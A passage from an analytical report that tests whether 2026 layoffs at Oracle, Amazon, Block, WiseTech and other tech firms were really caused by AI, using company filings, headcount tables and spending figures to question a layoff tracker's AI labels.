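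The new sentence is in the past tense and concerns AI in Oracle's own operations, so it describes jobs the company had already cut because it was using AI. It is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview because investors can sue over false statements in an annual report. But it comes from the section on risks, where companies tend to mention anything that might later cause trouble. Oracle did not say how many jobs AI had eliminated, and it introduced the sentence with "in addition", which makes AI one reason among several.

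Elsewhere in the report, Oracle put more weight on its cloud business. The note on restructuring costs describes a plan to carry out "certain strategic measures" and improve efficiency, including by adopting AI "across certain functions". In a passage on the year's results that does not mention AI, Oracle wrote that most of the plan's initiatives served its emphasis on cloud products, and that investment in those products offset some of the savings.

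RationalFX's label is partly defensible, because Oracle's cloud strategy is arguably also an AI strategy. Cloud infrastructure, the part of the business that rents out computing power, produced 84% of the growth in Oracle's cloud revenue that year after currency adjustments, and demand from AI companies explains much of the data-centre construction. If "AI-driven" covers everything Oracle did to become a bigger supplier of computing for AI, most of the strategic changes on its list count too.

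Even so, "entirely" is hard to defend, because ordinary turnover of products and managers continued in 2026. Oracle restructures regularly, and spent $404 million on it in fiscal 2024 and $299 million in fiscal 2025. If a normal year costs between $300 million and $400 million, then roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 2026 restructuring might have happened without any added influence from AI. This estimate is crude, since severance costs are not headcounts and AI may already have influenced the earlier cuts.

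### Did AI replace the workers?

The strongest evidence of replacement is a results release from three weeks before the layoffs. Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models for generating code had become so efficient that it was restructuring its product development teams into smaller groups. It said the technology let it build more software in less time "with fewer people". Oracle was clearly claiming that AI was already replacing workers, but the claim covers only product development, and Oracle has an interest in advertising how well AI works because it sells AI-based software.

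If coding tools were behind most of the layoffs, research and development should have shrunk much more than the rest of the company. The two annual reports allow a comparison:

| Line of business | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −14% |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −19% |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −8% |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −10% |
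| General and administrative | 12,000 | 11,000 | −8% |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −33% |
| All employees | 162,000 | 141,000 | −13% |

Research and development shrank about as fast as the company overall, while sales and marketing shrank faster. The percentage for hardware is unreliable because Oracle rounds to the nearest thousand. Even if AI coding tools explain the entire net fall in research and development, they would account for 7,000 jobs, or a third of the total.

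AI could also have replaced people in other departments. Canadian HR Reporter relayed press reports that Oracle was testing AI agents on routine database administration, which used to require teams of engineers. Oracle would still have been finding out whether the agents could do the work, so the test is better evidence that it expected to replace people than that it already had. Ford's description of cuts to jobs that Oracle expected to need less also supports this reading.

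### Money for data centres

A shift in spending is a stronger explanation, because it can account for cuts in any department. Oracle's capital spending rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, which left a gap of almost $24 billion before dividends. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. The savings that TD Cowen estimated, $8 billion to $10 billion, would not have closed the gap, but a company in this position has good reason to cut its payroll.

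This also helps explain why Oracle would dismiss so many people after a 95% jump in net income, a question raised by several reports, including RationalFX's. When Oracle buys servers for a data centre, it pays for them soon afterwards but spreads the expense over years in its accounts, so it can report large profits while running short of cash. The 95% figure was also out of date by the time of the layoffs. It came from the quarter to November, when net income was $6.13 billion. In the next quarter, net income was $3.7 billion.

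In the March release, Oracle said most of the quarter's increase in orders came from large AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise extra funds, because customers would pay in advance for the chips or supply their own. If so, the data centres put less pressure on the payroll than Oracle's total capital spending suggests. But Oracle was then partway through raising up to $50 billion, which gave it a reason to play down its need for cash. In June, it planned to raise another $40 billion for the coming year, with net capital spending of around $70 billion, Cyprus Mail reported.

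There are also signs of a skills shift. In fiscal 2026, Oracle filled 20% of its open positions above entry level internally, down from 29% the year before, so it relied more on outside recruits for those jobs. Employee costs in research and development rose by $234 million, although the department ended the year with 7,000 fewer people. Hiring more expensive specialists could explain the increase, but so could the timing of the layoffs, since many of the people laid off had been on the payroll for most of the year. In September, after the annual report, *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring, but hiring continues* (Hale, 2026) reported another round of layoffs while Oracle kept recruiting for AI and data-centre jobs.

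Analysts tended to favour the spending and strategy explanations. TVP World's *Oracle lays off thousands as it shifts to AI cloud infrastructure* cites analysts who saw a move from traditional software towards cloud services and AI data centres, not just AI taking over jobs. TradingPlatforms also attributed the cuts to the cost of AI infrastructure, but a few paragraphs later in its report, printed by the Oman Observer, it described automation as replacing "a wide range of administrative, support, and technical functions" at Oracle.

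AI probably led to most of Oracle's layoffs in the quarter, mainly because Oracle needed money for data centres and was reorganising around them. Some employees, particularly in product development, probably lost their jobs because AI had made their teams more productive. But nothing Oracle has published supports the idea that AI had taken over the work of 25,254 people, or even that Oracle laid off that many.

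## Amazon: labelled AI in 2025, but apparently not in 2026

RationalFX labelled all of Oracle's layoffs as AI-linked. It seems not to have applied that label to Amazon's 16,000 layoffs, the second-largest entry in the tally, although it had applied it to 14,000 jobs that Amazon cut three months earlier. Counting the 16,000 as AI-linked would have raised the AI share from 47.9% to 68.3%.

### The labels

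RationalFX counted 19,555 layoffs at Amazon in 2025. The 14,000 from late October came first on its list of that year's AI layoffs and made up a fifth of the 69,840 total. The list appears in African Eye Report's *2025's AI-related Tech Job Cuts Neared 70,000* (2026). In another release, printed as ITEdgeNews' *New report* (2026), RationalFX based the AI label on a memo in which Amazon had told employees that AI was the reason.

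Amazon announced the 16,000 layoffs on 28 January 2026. In February, RationalFX counted 30,700 tech layoffs for the year so far, more than half of them at Amazon, but only "at least 1,430 confirmed AI-related job cuts", according to the text that ITEdgeNews (2026) published. In March, the AI-linked total was 9,238, still well below Amazon's 16,000. Amazon is not among the eight companies on the March AI list, which account for all but 40 of the 9,238 layoffs.

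The text of the April release has no full AI list, but subtraction gives nearly the same answer:

| Step | AI-linked layoffs left |
|---|---|
| RationalFX's AI-linked total | 37,638 |
| Subtract Oracle (25,254) | 12,384 |
| Subtract Block (4,000) | 8,384 |
| Subtract the four Australian companies (4,450) | 3,934 |
| Subtract Livspace, eBay, Pinterest, Angi and MercadoLibre, from the March list (2,944) | 990 |

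Without Oracle's jobs, the AI-labelled total is 3,616 short of Amazon's 16,000. Even if RationalFX labelled only part of Oracle's entry as AI-related, Oracle made up more than two thirds of the total, which leaves fewer than 12,546 jobs for all other companies. RationalFX could still have labelled a small part of Amazon's round, but at most 990 jobs if it kept its March labels.

RationalFX's commentary doesn't match its own list. In the March release, which ITEdgeNews also printed, RationalFX analyst Alan Cohen said that "Block and Amazon have explicitly tied workforce reductions to AI and automation". If that was true of Amazon's January layoffs, the AI-linked total in the same release should have been 25,238. Cohen may have been thinking of the company's October layoffs.

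### What Amazon said about the cuts

In June 2025 Amazon published a memo in which its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company would need fewer people in some jobs and more in others as it adopted AI. He thought it hard to know where this would end up, but expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years". He announced no layoffs and did not say how many jobs would go. At the time, Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, which Jassy called a small fraction of what was to come.

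On 28 October Amazon (2025) published a message from Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, announcing that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Galetti described the cuts as a continuation of earlier work, "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards the company's "biggest bets". Galetti mentioned AI only later, when explaining why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. Galetti called it "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet", wrote that it was helping companies innovate faster, and concluded that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up.

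Galetti argued that AI had sped up competition and that a company with fewer managers can move faster. AI was part of that reasoning, but Galetti did not write that it was doing the work of the 14,000 or soon would be. The "biggest bets" might point to a shift in spending, since AI data centres were among Amazon's largest investments, but Galetti didn't say what the bets were. RationalFX's summary of the memo, that AI was the reason for the cuts, was too strong.

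Amazon rejected that reading almost at once. The Daily Beast's *Jeff Bezos-Owned Amazon Axes Thousands of Jobs in Artificial Intelligence Bloodbath* reported that a spokesperson denied AI was behind the vast majority of the cuts. On 30 October, Evercore ISI analyst Mark Mahaney asked Jassy whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He attributed them to culture, saying Amazon had grown so fast that it had too many layers, which slowed decisions and weakened the "ownership" felt by the people doing the work.

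Amazon's workforce did grow, from 798,000 in December 2019 to about 1.55 million by the time of the cuts, including 350,000 corporate employees, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs*. But Jassy left room for AI to drive later cuts when he said "not right now, at least", and he went on to say that the current transformation in technology made it important to be lean. Galetti had written something similar, so the two disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

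Galetti announced the second round in a message that Amazon (2026) published on 28 January, giving the reasons as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* pointed out that the message did not mention AI. Galetti said that many teams had finished reorganising in October and that others had needed until January. Hallam's *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (2026) treated the 16,000 cuts as completing a single move to cut around 30,000 corporate jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025) had reported during the first round that more cuts were likely in 2026.

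Amazon also repeated its denial, saying in an emailed statement quoted by Carrier Management (2026) that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions". It did not rule out AI as the reason for the rest. Amazon gave no figure, but if "vast majority" meant 90%, the rest would be 1,600 jobs.

### Looking for a rule

RationalFX may have applied a consistent rule that it did not publish. The table below shows the results of applying five possible rules to both rounds of Amazon layoffs. It also includes Oracle's March layoffs, because a rule that fits only Amazon is of little use.

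| A layoff is AI-linked if... | Amazon, October 2025 | Amazon, January 2026 | Oracle, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the announcement to staff mentions AI | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| the chief executive attributes the cuts to AI | No | No | Not clearly |
| the employer has said AI lets it manage with fewer people, or will | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| news reports connect the cuts to AI | Yes | Some do | Yes |
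| the employer is spending heavily on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **RationalFX's label** | **AI-linked** | **Apparently not AI-linked** | **AI-linked** |

Labelling layoffs by the first announcement explains both Amazon labels and fits RationalFX's remark about the memo. But Galetti presented the January cuts as completing work begun in October, so a compiler who accepted AI as the reason for the first round had little cause to drop it for the second. The rule also fails for Oracle, whose email to staff apparently did not mention AI.

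The chief executive's statements don't explain the apparent change in labelling either. About three months before RationalFX put the October cuts at the top of its 2025 list, Jassy had said they were not AI-driven, so the firm had plenty of time to take the remark into account. If his June forecast is the basis for the label, both rounds belong on the list.

Press framing is harder to test because the January coverage was mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in its second paragraph that Amazon planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) put Amazon's own explanation in the headline. By March, the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) listed Amazon with Atlassian and Block among companies that had attributed layoffs to AI, although Amazon had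 by then repeatedly denied this. Someone who labelled layoffs from news stories could have chosen either label for January, depending on which stories they read. This rule fits all three of RationalFX's labels only because it can be made to fit almost any label.

Most likely, RationalFX had no fixed rule and whoever filled in the spreadsheet decided case by case. RationalFX may also have become stricter about Amazon after the denials, but then it is odd that it applied such a loose standard to Oracle two months later.

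### The case for each label

The best argument for labelling Amazon's cuts as AI-linked is that the company needed to save money while it spent heavily on AI. On the October call, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said he expected capital spending of about $125 billion in 2025 and more in 2026, much of it for AI. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was only $14.8 billion over the previous twelve months. Verdict (2025) argued that AI was the reason for the layoffs because Amazon had to keep its finances healthy to go on borrowing for data centres.

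A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Assuming each corporate job costs Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting 30,000 of them would save $7.5 billion a year. That is only 6% of Amazon's 2025 capital spending, but about half of its free cash flow. However, Amazon was under less pressure than Oracle because it still had cash left after its capital spending, and Jassy explicitly denied a financial motive.

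TradingPlatforms, whose tally is otherwise very close to RationalFX's, did attribute Amazon layoffs to AI. It had counted 17,094 AI-linked layoffs there by the summer, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026). The article supports this only with Jassy's forecast that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years, which is poor evidence about why Amazon cut particular jobs in January. The two publishers worked from much the same layoffs but disagreed about whether to attribute 16,000 of them to AI.

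Amazon's history weakens the case for the AI label. Galetti traced the removal of layers to a note Jassy sent the year before the October cuts, so the campaign began before the June memo on AI. CRN counted another 27,000 corporate layoffs at Amazon between late 2022 and early 2023, when offices barely used generative AI. Amazon could well have made cuts on that scale again without AI, so on the counterfactual test, a large part of the 30,000 jobs would probably have been cut anyway.

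Amazon's denials also deserve some weight because it sells AI services, and a story about AI making its own staff more productive would have been good advertising. Plumb, who had worked at Amazon for eight years, told the Associated Press that a "bloated" company could cut staff, credit AI and please its investors. That would be AI washing, and Amazon mostly did the reverse. But Amazon also had a motive to deny that AI was behind the cuts. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) described how the October cuts had set off fears of an AI "job apocalypse", which few employers want to be associated with.

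It is very hard to justify counting only one of Amazon's two rounds as AI-linked. Judging by the stated reasons, neither belongs in a count of jobs that AI replaced. If "AI-linked" is broad enough to cover Oracle's need for data-centre money, there is a reasonable case for including both.

### Amazon's later cuts

Amazon has continued to give the same kind of explanation. In July 2026 it cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds large AI models. A spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus" on the projects that mattered most to customers (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). Someone tallying layoffs carelessly could easily attribute these to AI just because the employees worked on it.

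Amazon laid off more corporate staff on 1 December. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) put the number at fewer than 1,000, and a spokesperson quoted in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) described it as a "relatively small number of roles". *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) quotes the company's statement most fully. Despite that headline, the quoted statement does not mention AI. The spokesperson, Brad Glasser, spoke of team structures and moving fast.

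Grace L. also reported that Amazon told a Seattle news site these layoffs were part of cuts it had already announced. If Amazon meant the 16,000 cuts from January, a tracker that adds the December layoffs to its total will count them twice.

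## Block: 4,000 layoffs that the chief executive attributed to AI

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the company's 4,000 layoffs to AI, whereas Amazon denied that AI was behind most of its own. Block owns Square, which processes card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, a payments app that also offers banking and loans. If RationalFX labelled all 4,000 layoffs as AI-linked, they make up 11% of its AI-linked total. No employer with a larger entry gave AI as its main reason.

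### What Dorsey said

Dorsey announced the cuts on 26 February 2026 in a note to staff, which he posted on X, and in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He wrote in the letter that the company would go from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 were leaving or "entering into consultation", the talks that some countries require before a layoff. Block had 10,205 employees at the end of 2025, so the planned reduction was closer to 4,200, and RationalFX's entry is, if anything, slightly low.

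Dorsey argued that "intelligence tools" had changed how to build and run a company. He wrote that a "significantly smaller team" using Block's tools could "do more and do it better", and that Block was already seeing this internally. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. He also stressed that Block was doing well. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services) had risen 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion.

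The best known of the tools is goose, an AI agent that uses language models for tasks such as drafting emails and automating routine work. Amrita Ahuja, who runs both finance and operations at Block, told Estrada (2026) in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* that staff had used goose for about 18 months. She said that one lending-risk model, which previously took a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of that time with the new tools. In her remarks for Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call*, she said that production code shipped per engineer had risen more than 40% since September.

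A 40% gain in code shipped per engineer is too small to explain the cuts. With that gain, Block could have shipped the same amount of code with 29% fewer engineers, but it cut over 40% of the whole company, including people who write no code. Ahuja told investors that some automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" and others "earlier in their maturity". In a note quoted by VentureBeat, Dorsey described a choice between acting at once and cutting "gradually over months or years as this shift plays out". If the shift still had to play out, some of the 4,000 were doing work that AI could not yet do. Dorsey's claim therefore covered both work that AI had already taken over, which is best documented in engineering, and work that he expected it to take over.

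In its February *Form 8-K* (2026), Block gave regulators a blander reason for the cuts, which was to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". The filing itself mentioned AI only among the risks, where Block warned that the "expected benefits" of its AI tools might not materialise. Block attached Dorsey's letter, but as a document "furnished" rather than "filed", which spares Block one form of legal liability. Oracle had done roughly the reverse, leaving AI out of its explanation to staff and mentioning it in its annual report. The wording of Block's filing is fairly standard, though, and its "operating model" may well have meant the one Dorsey described.

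### Which jobs went

Neither Dorsey's letter nor the February filing breaks the cuts down by role. Ahuja told Estrada that managers had no percentage target from above and planned around Block's need to protect reliable platforms, compliance and risk control, and the ability to deliver new products. In Dorsey's account, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, the leaders tried out new AI models over the December holidays, agreed that the company could not stay the same size, and worked out the minimum number of people it needed.

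Working on AI did not protect employees from the layoffs. One who worked on goose lost their job only weeks after joining, according to Fortune (2026). Bersin (2026) points out in *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* that none of the seven employees Business Insider interviewed was clear how the transformation would happen. The sample is small, but more of them should have noticed if AI had already taken over most of the work. Ahuja also expected Block to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, so the plan included some shift in skills.

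### The case that Block had overhired

Many people didn't believe Dorsey, mainly because Block had grown so fast during the pandemic. The 2019 figure below comes from Malik's *Block & Tackle* (2026), and the figures for 2020 to 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Block, Inc. (XYZ)* (2026).

| End of year | Employees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | |
| 2020 | 5,477 | +1,642 |
| 2021 | 8,521 | +3,044 |
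| 2022 | 12,428 | +3,907 |
| 2023 | 12,985 | +557 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | −1,613 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | −1,167 |
| After the February 2026 plan | just under 6,000 | about −4,200 |

Will Slaughter called the cuts the unwinding of "less than half an insane COVID overhiring binge" in a post that VentureBeat quoted. Another critic, the entrepreneur Marcelo P. Lima, pointed to Twitter, which Dorsey used to run. Lima said that Elon Musk dismissed 80% of its staff within five months, before coding agents such as Claude Code existed, and that the product improved.

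Malik, a technology writer and investor, noted that Block earned about $167,000 in operating income per employee in 2025, compared with $269,000 at PayPal and $281,000 at the Dutch payments company Adyen. He also noted that Block had spent $68.1 million on a company party five months before the layoffs, and that Dorsey had told staff in February that a "sizable portion" of them had been "phoning it in". If Dorsey was right, Block had a reason to dismiss those employees regardless of what AI could do.

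Dorsey admitted part of this. He replied to Slaughter that Block had overhired because he had wrongly built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but that it had corrected this in mid-2024. He wrote that the critics were ignoring the complexity Block had taken on through lending, banking and "buy now, pay later" credit. He also said gross profit per person had stayed at around $500,000 from 2019 until 2024, and Block was now aiming for more than $2 million. Ahuja gave Estrada similar figures, about $750,000 for 2024 and $1 million for 2025, and said, "I don't think this is about bloat."

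The target of $2 million in gross profit per person is poor evidence for either side, because the layoffs produce most of the increase. Block's February forecast of $12.2 billion in gross profit for 2026 comes to $1.2 million per person with the old workforce and $2 million with the new one. The earlier gains also may not have come from more productive staff. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, Block's quarterly gross profit grew by $561 million, and 68% of that came from the category that includes lending. A lender can increase its gross profit by lending more money, without each employee doing more work.

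Malik's comparison has a similar weakness. His figures put gross profit per employee at about $1 million at Block, $660,000 at PayPal and $530,000 at Adyen, so Block was the most efficient of the three by that measure. It ranks last on operating income because it spends so much of its gross profit on salaries, parties and losses on loans, which it counts as an operating expense. The comparison shows that Block had high costs, but not that it had too many people.

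Overhiring cannot easily explain the full size of the cut either. The cut brings Block down to just under 6,000 people, not far above the 5,477 it had at the end of 2020. At Dorsey's $500,000 per person, the 2020 workforce would have produced about $2.7 billion in gross profit, less than a quarter of what Block forecast for 2026. Since 2020 the company has also added large businesses, including the credit company Afterpay, which brought some of the new employees with them. If Block had hired carefully, it would probably have ended 2025 with fewer than 10,205 people, but perhaps not as few as 6,000.

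### Cuts that were already under way

Block had been shrinking for two years before Dorsey cited AI. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that Dorsey was replacing the separate business units with company-wide departments such as engineering and sales. Block was also capping its workforce at 12,000 employees.

The next large round came in March 2025, when Block cut 931 jobs. According to Dorsey's email, reported by Payments Dive, the company cut 460 people for performance, 391 for "strategy" and 80 managers to flatten the hierarchy. Block also closed 748 open positions. Dorsey told staff that none of this was about hitting a financial target or "replacing folks with AI". PYMNTS's *Block Cuts 8% of Staff Citing 'Strategy' and 'Performance' Issues* also quotes the email, in which he said that a flatter organisation would "move faster". Eleven months later,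 he made much the same argument for a smaller company, but also cited AI.

On 7 February 2026, less than three weeks before Block announced the 4,000 layoffs, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that the company was warning hundreds of employees during annual reviews that they might lose their jobs. Up to 10% of the workforce, or about 1,000 people, was at risk. *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*, published by The Block, a news site unrelated to the company, described the plan as the third significant reduction in roughly two years.

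As a rough guess, 1,000 to 1,400 of the 4,200 jobs would have gone even without the AI plan. Block's headcount fell by an average of 1,390 a year in 2024 and 2025, and another fall of that size in 2026 would have accounted for a third of the 4,200. The performance reviews alone could have accounted for a quarter. The true number could be lower, because AI may have influenced the earlier cuts and because, by Dorsey's account, the leaders had already decided to shrink the company when the reviews took place. It could be higher if investors would have forced a larger cut anyway.

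### The share price

Block's shares had lost 72% of their value over five years, according to Malik. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) reported that the falling share price had put Dorsey under pressure, though he denied that the layoffs were related to financial performance. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) also linked Block's restructuring since 2024 to its lagging shares.

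*Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Block's shares rose about 26% in after-hours trading, from $54.53 before the announcement to nearly $69. Malik thought investors were rewarding the cut and not the story about AI. The price increase isn't enough to determine which they were rewarding, since a smaller payroll raises profits whether or not software takes over the work. Block had also raised its 2026 gross profit forecast that day, from $11.98 billion to $12.2 billion. But the increase shows that an executive in Dorsey's position had something to gain from announcing a large cut and describing it as a step forward.

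### Output after the cuts

Dorsey's next letter to shareholders, in Block's May *Form 8-K* (2026), gives the most detailed figures on the work itself. By mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. If 40% of the engineers had left by then, Block was still making about 50% more changes in total than in January.

An internal system called Builderbot was making 15% of the code changes almost by itself, with people deciding only whether to put them into use. This is the clearest sign that AI had taken over work at Block, because a specific piece of software was doing a task that engineers used to do. The share was still only 15%, though, and the number of changes is a crude measure of output. One change might fix a typo while another adds a new product, and AI makes it easy to produce many small ones.

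Block reported that its software had become more reliable, whereas cutting too many staff might also have made its service worse. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, and it continued to improve in the two months after the layoffs. Dorsey credited AI and a wider effort to improve reliability. However, most of the first quarter came before the layoffs, and the rate can fall without a drop in the number of incidents if engineers make more changes. The measure also leaves out customer support and fraud checks, where understaffing would lead to longer waits or missed cases.

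In August Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster despite the cuts and that other businesses could copy its approach, according to Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*. By November Block had launched Builderlab, a platform that sells its internal AI tools to other companies, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese business news site 商傳媒. Dorsey therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that these tools let Block run with half the staff.

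Even if all of Block's figures are right, they can't show what would have happened without AI. An overstaffed company could also get more from each engineer after removing management layers and weak performers, as Lima's Twitter example is meant to show. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing Block with a similar company that made the same cuts without the tools, or one that had the tools and kept its staff.

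Rehiring would be more informative. If Block refilled the same jobs within a year or so, that would count heavily against the idea that AI had taken them over. Hiring for other jobs would not count heavily against it. Block expanded its field sales team in the first quarter, for instance, but salespeople who visit restaurants do not do the work of dismissed programmers. If the workforce stayed near 6,000, that would show only that Block can manage with that many people.

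### Financial results

Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, when it expected to record most of the cost of the layoffs. Its adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and some other costs, was a record $728 million. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, the restructuring had cost $495 million by September, or roughly $120,000 for each of the 4,200 jobs.

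Block's gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion in the third quarter, and dpa-AFX's *Block Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026) put net profit at $565.6 million. Block raised its gross profit forecast for the year to $12.63 billion. The shares gained 15.3% the day after the results and closed at $87.63, about 60% above their price before the layoffs, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026).

Adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed this almost entirely to Cash App's lending, but that probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expected them to save $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, they would have saved $200 million to $225 million in the quarter, about half of the $443 million increase. So the cuts clearly benefited shareholders, at least so far, though cutting any 4,200 jobs that Block turned out not to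 need would have saved the same amount, whether or not AI had replaced them.

商傳媒 took an 11% fall in product development spending, to $636 million, while gross profit grew as a sign that AI was doing the work of departed staff. But 11% is a small drop for a company that planned to cut about 40% of its workforce. Block may have cut its product teams less deeply than the rest of the company, in which case the figures on code cover a part of the company that lost relatively few people. Or the remaining engineers may cost much more each, in pay or in AI tools.

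### The November layoffs

On 4 November, the day after it published those results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations as the affected units. Block did not disclose how many people would leave. In February, Dorsey had justified a single large cut partly by saying that "repeated rounds of cuts are destructive to morale".

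The internal message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. That phrase describes tools replacing workers now more directly than most of what Dorsey wrote in February, and it would fit a company whose tools had become able to do jobs it could not automate earlier in the year. A tally that relies on employers mentioning AI could easily miss this case.

Dorsey's account of the February layoffs has also become more like Amazon's. On 5 December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported his explanation that the chain of command had slowed the flow of information and that Block needed fewer managers. His original note had already paired the AI tools with "smaller and flatter teams", so his account has not changed completely. AI may have made some managers unnecessary by passing on information they used to carry. But Dorsey had also removed managers to flatten the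 company in March 2025, when he said AI had nothing to do with it.

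## The smaller entries: WiseTech, Atlassian, Telstra, Pinterest, eBay and Livspace

Few employers tied their layoffs to AI as plainly as Block did. Six of RationalFX's smaller entries add up to 6,725 layoffs, or 18% of its AI-linked total if RationalFX kept the labels from its March edition. It seems to have labelled all six companies' cuts as AI-linked, though the stated reasons range from a claim that AI had transformed software engineering to a denial that AI was replacing anyone.

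| Company | RationalFX's number | Employer's stated reason | Timing | Link to AI that the reason supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiseTech | 2,000 | AI makes engineers and support staff more productive; also higher margins and a "higher-performance culture" | February 2026 to as late as June 2027 | Current and expected replacement |
| Atlassian | 1,600 | Money for AI and enterprise sales, profitability, a new mix of skills | March to June 2026 | Spending shift and skills shift |
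| Telstra | 650 | Outsourcing and a simpler business; denied replacing roles with AI | Proposed in February 2026, mostly for completion by 30 June | None directly |
| Pinterest | 675 | Resources for AI roles and products, less office space, a reorganised sales force | Announced in January 2026 | Skills shift and spending shift |
| eBay | 800 | None quoted by RationalFX | Announced by early March 2026 | None established |
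| Livspace | 1,000 | Becoming an "AI-native" company | Announced by early March 2026 | Unclear |

### WiseTech: a plan that runs into 2027

WiseTech Global is a Sydney company whose main product, CargoWise, is software that freight companies use to manage shipments. On 25 February 2026 it told the Australian stock exchange that it expected to cut its product development and customer service teams by up to half. Its notice, *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), put the likely reduction at "approximately 2,000 roles in FY26 and into FY27". WiseTech's financial year runs from July to June, so the cuts could continue until June 2027. RationalFX counted all 2,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

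In August, WiseTech Global's *WTC record revenue, up 79%, exceeds guidance EBITDA, up 54%* (2026) reported that the programme had cut about 1,200 roles worldwide in the year to 30 June. If the company keeps to its February plan, it will cut another 800 this financial year.

Most of the 1,200 probably left after the quarter that RationalFX covered. According to WiseTech Global (2026), in slides for investors, the cuts will save $34 million over a full year but had saved only $3.5 million by 30 June. That is about 10% of a full year's savings, so the average job had been gone for only five or six weeks. A job that ended by 31 March would have produced at least three months of savings. If every job saved the same amount, no more than about 500 people can have left by then, a quarter of RationalFX's entry. (RationalFX counts announcements, so the 2,000 follows its usual practice.)

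WiseTech gave a stronger reason for the AI label than most employers in the tally. Its chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said in the February notice that the era of "manually writing code as the core act of engineering" was over. Capital Brief's *WiseTech Global reports 36% fall in 1H profit on e2open costs* quotes him telling analysts that the company would focus the cuts on "roles where we have seen AI dramatically improve throughput". Appoo was describing gains WiseTech had already made, so he was claiming that AI was already replacing workers.

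In the August slides, WiseTech reported that AI wrote or helped write over 90% of its code, that engineering productivity had risen 45%, and that customer service staff completed support tickets 22% faster. The figures exclude e2open, a US supply-chain software company that WiseTech bought in August 2025, although the job cuts include it.

With a 45% gain in productivity, a company can produce the same amount of software with 31% fewer engineers. If 2,000 jobs are half of the two teams, the teams had about 4,000 people, and the 1,200 cuts by June removed 30% of them. The reported gains roughly fit the cuts so far, at least in engineering, but would not justify halving the teams. The remaining 800 cuts look more like jobs the company expects AI to replace.

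WiseTech counted 1,827 improvements to CargoWise in the year to June, nearly 50% more than the year before, but only 767 of them came in the second half, when it began the cuts. That was 28% fewer than the 1,060 in the first half, though still about a quarter above the average half of the previous year. Departures can't explain much of the drop because most came late in the period. The company may simply have released more in the first half, and one improvement can be much larger than another.

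WiseTech also had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. It had borrowed $2.4 billion, mostly to buy e2open, and buyers often eliminate duplicate jobs after an acquisition. The February notice linked the 2,000 cuts to a focus on "higher-margin recurring revenue" and a "higher-performance culture". But WiseTech did not attribute every saving to AI. It reported $64 million of annual savings from the e2open merger separately from the $34 million it credited to the AI programme. However, it sells AI agents that it hopes will cut its customers' labour costs by up to 50%, and large cuts among its own staff help to advertise them.

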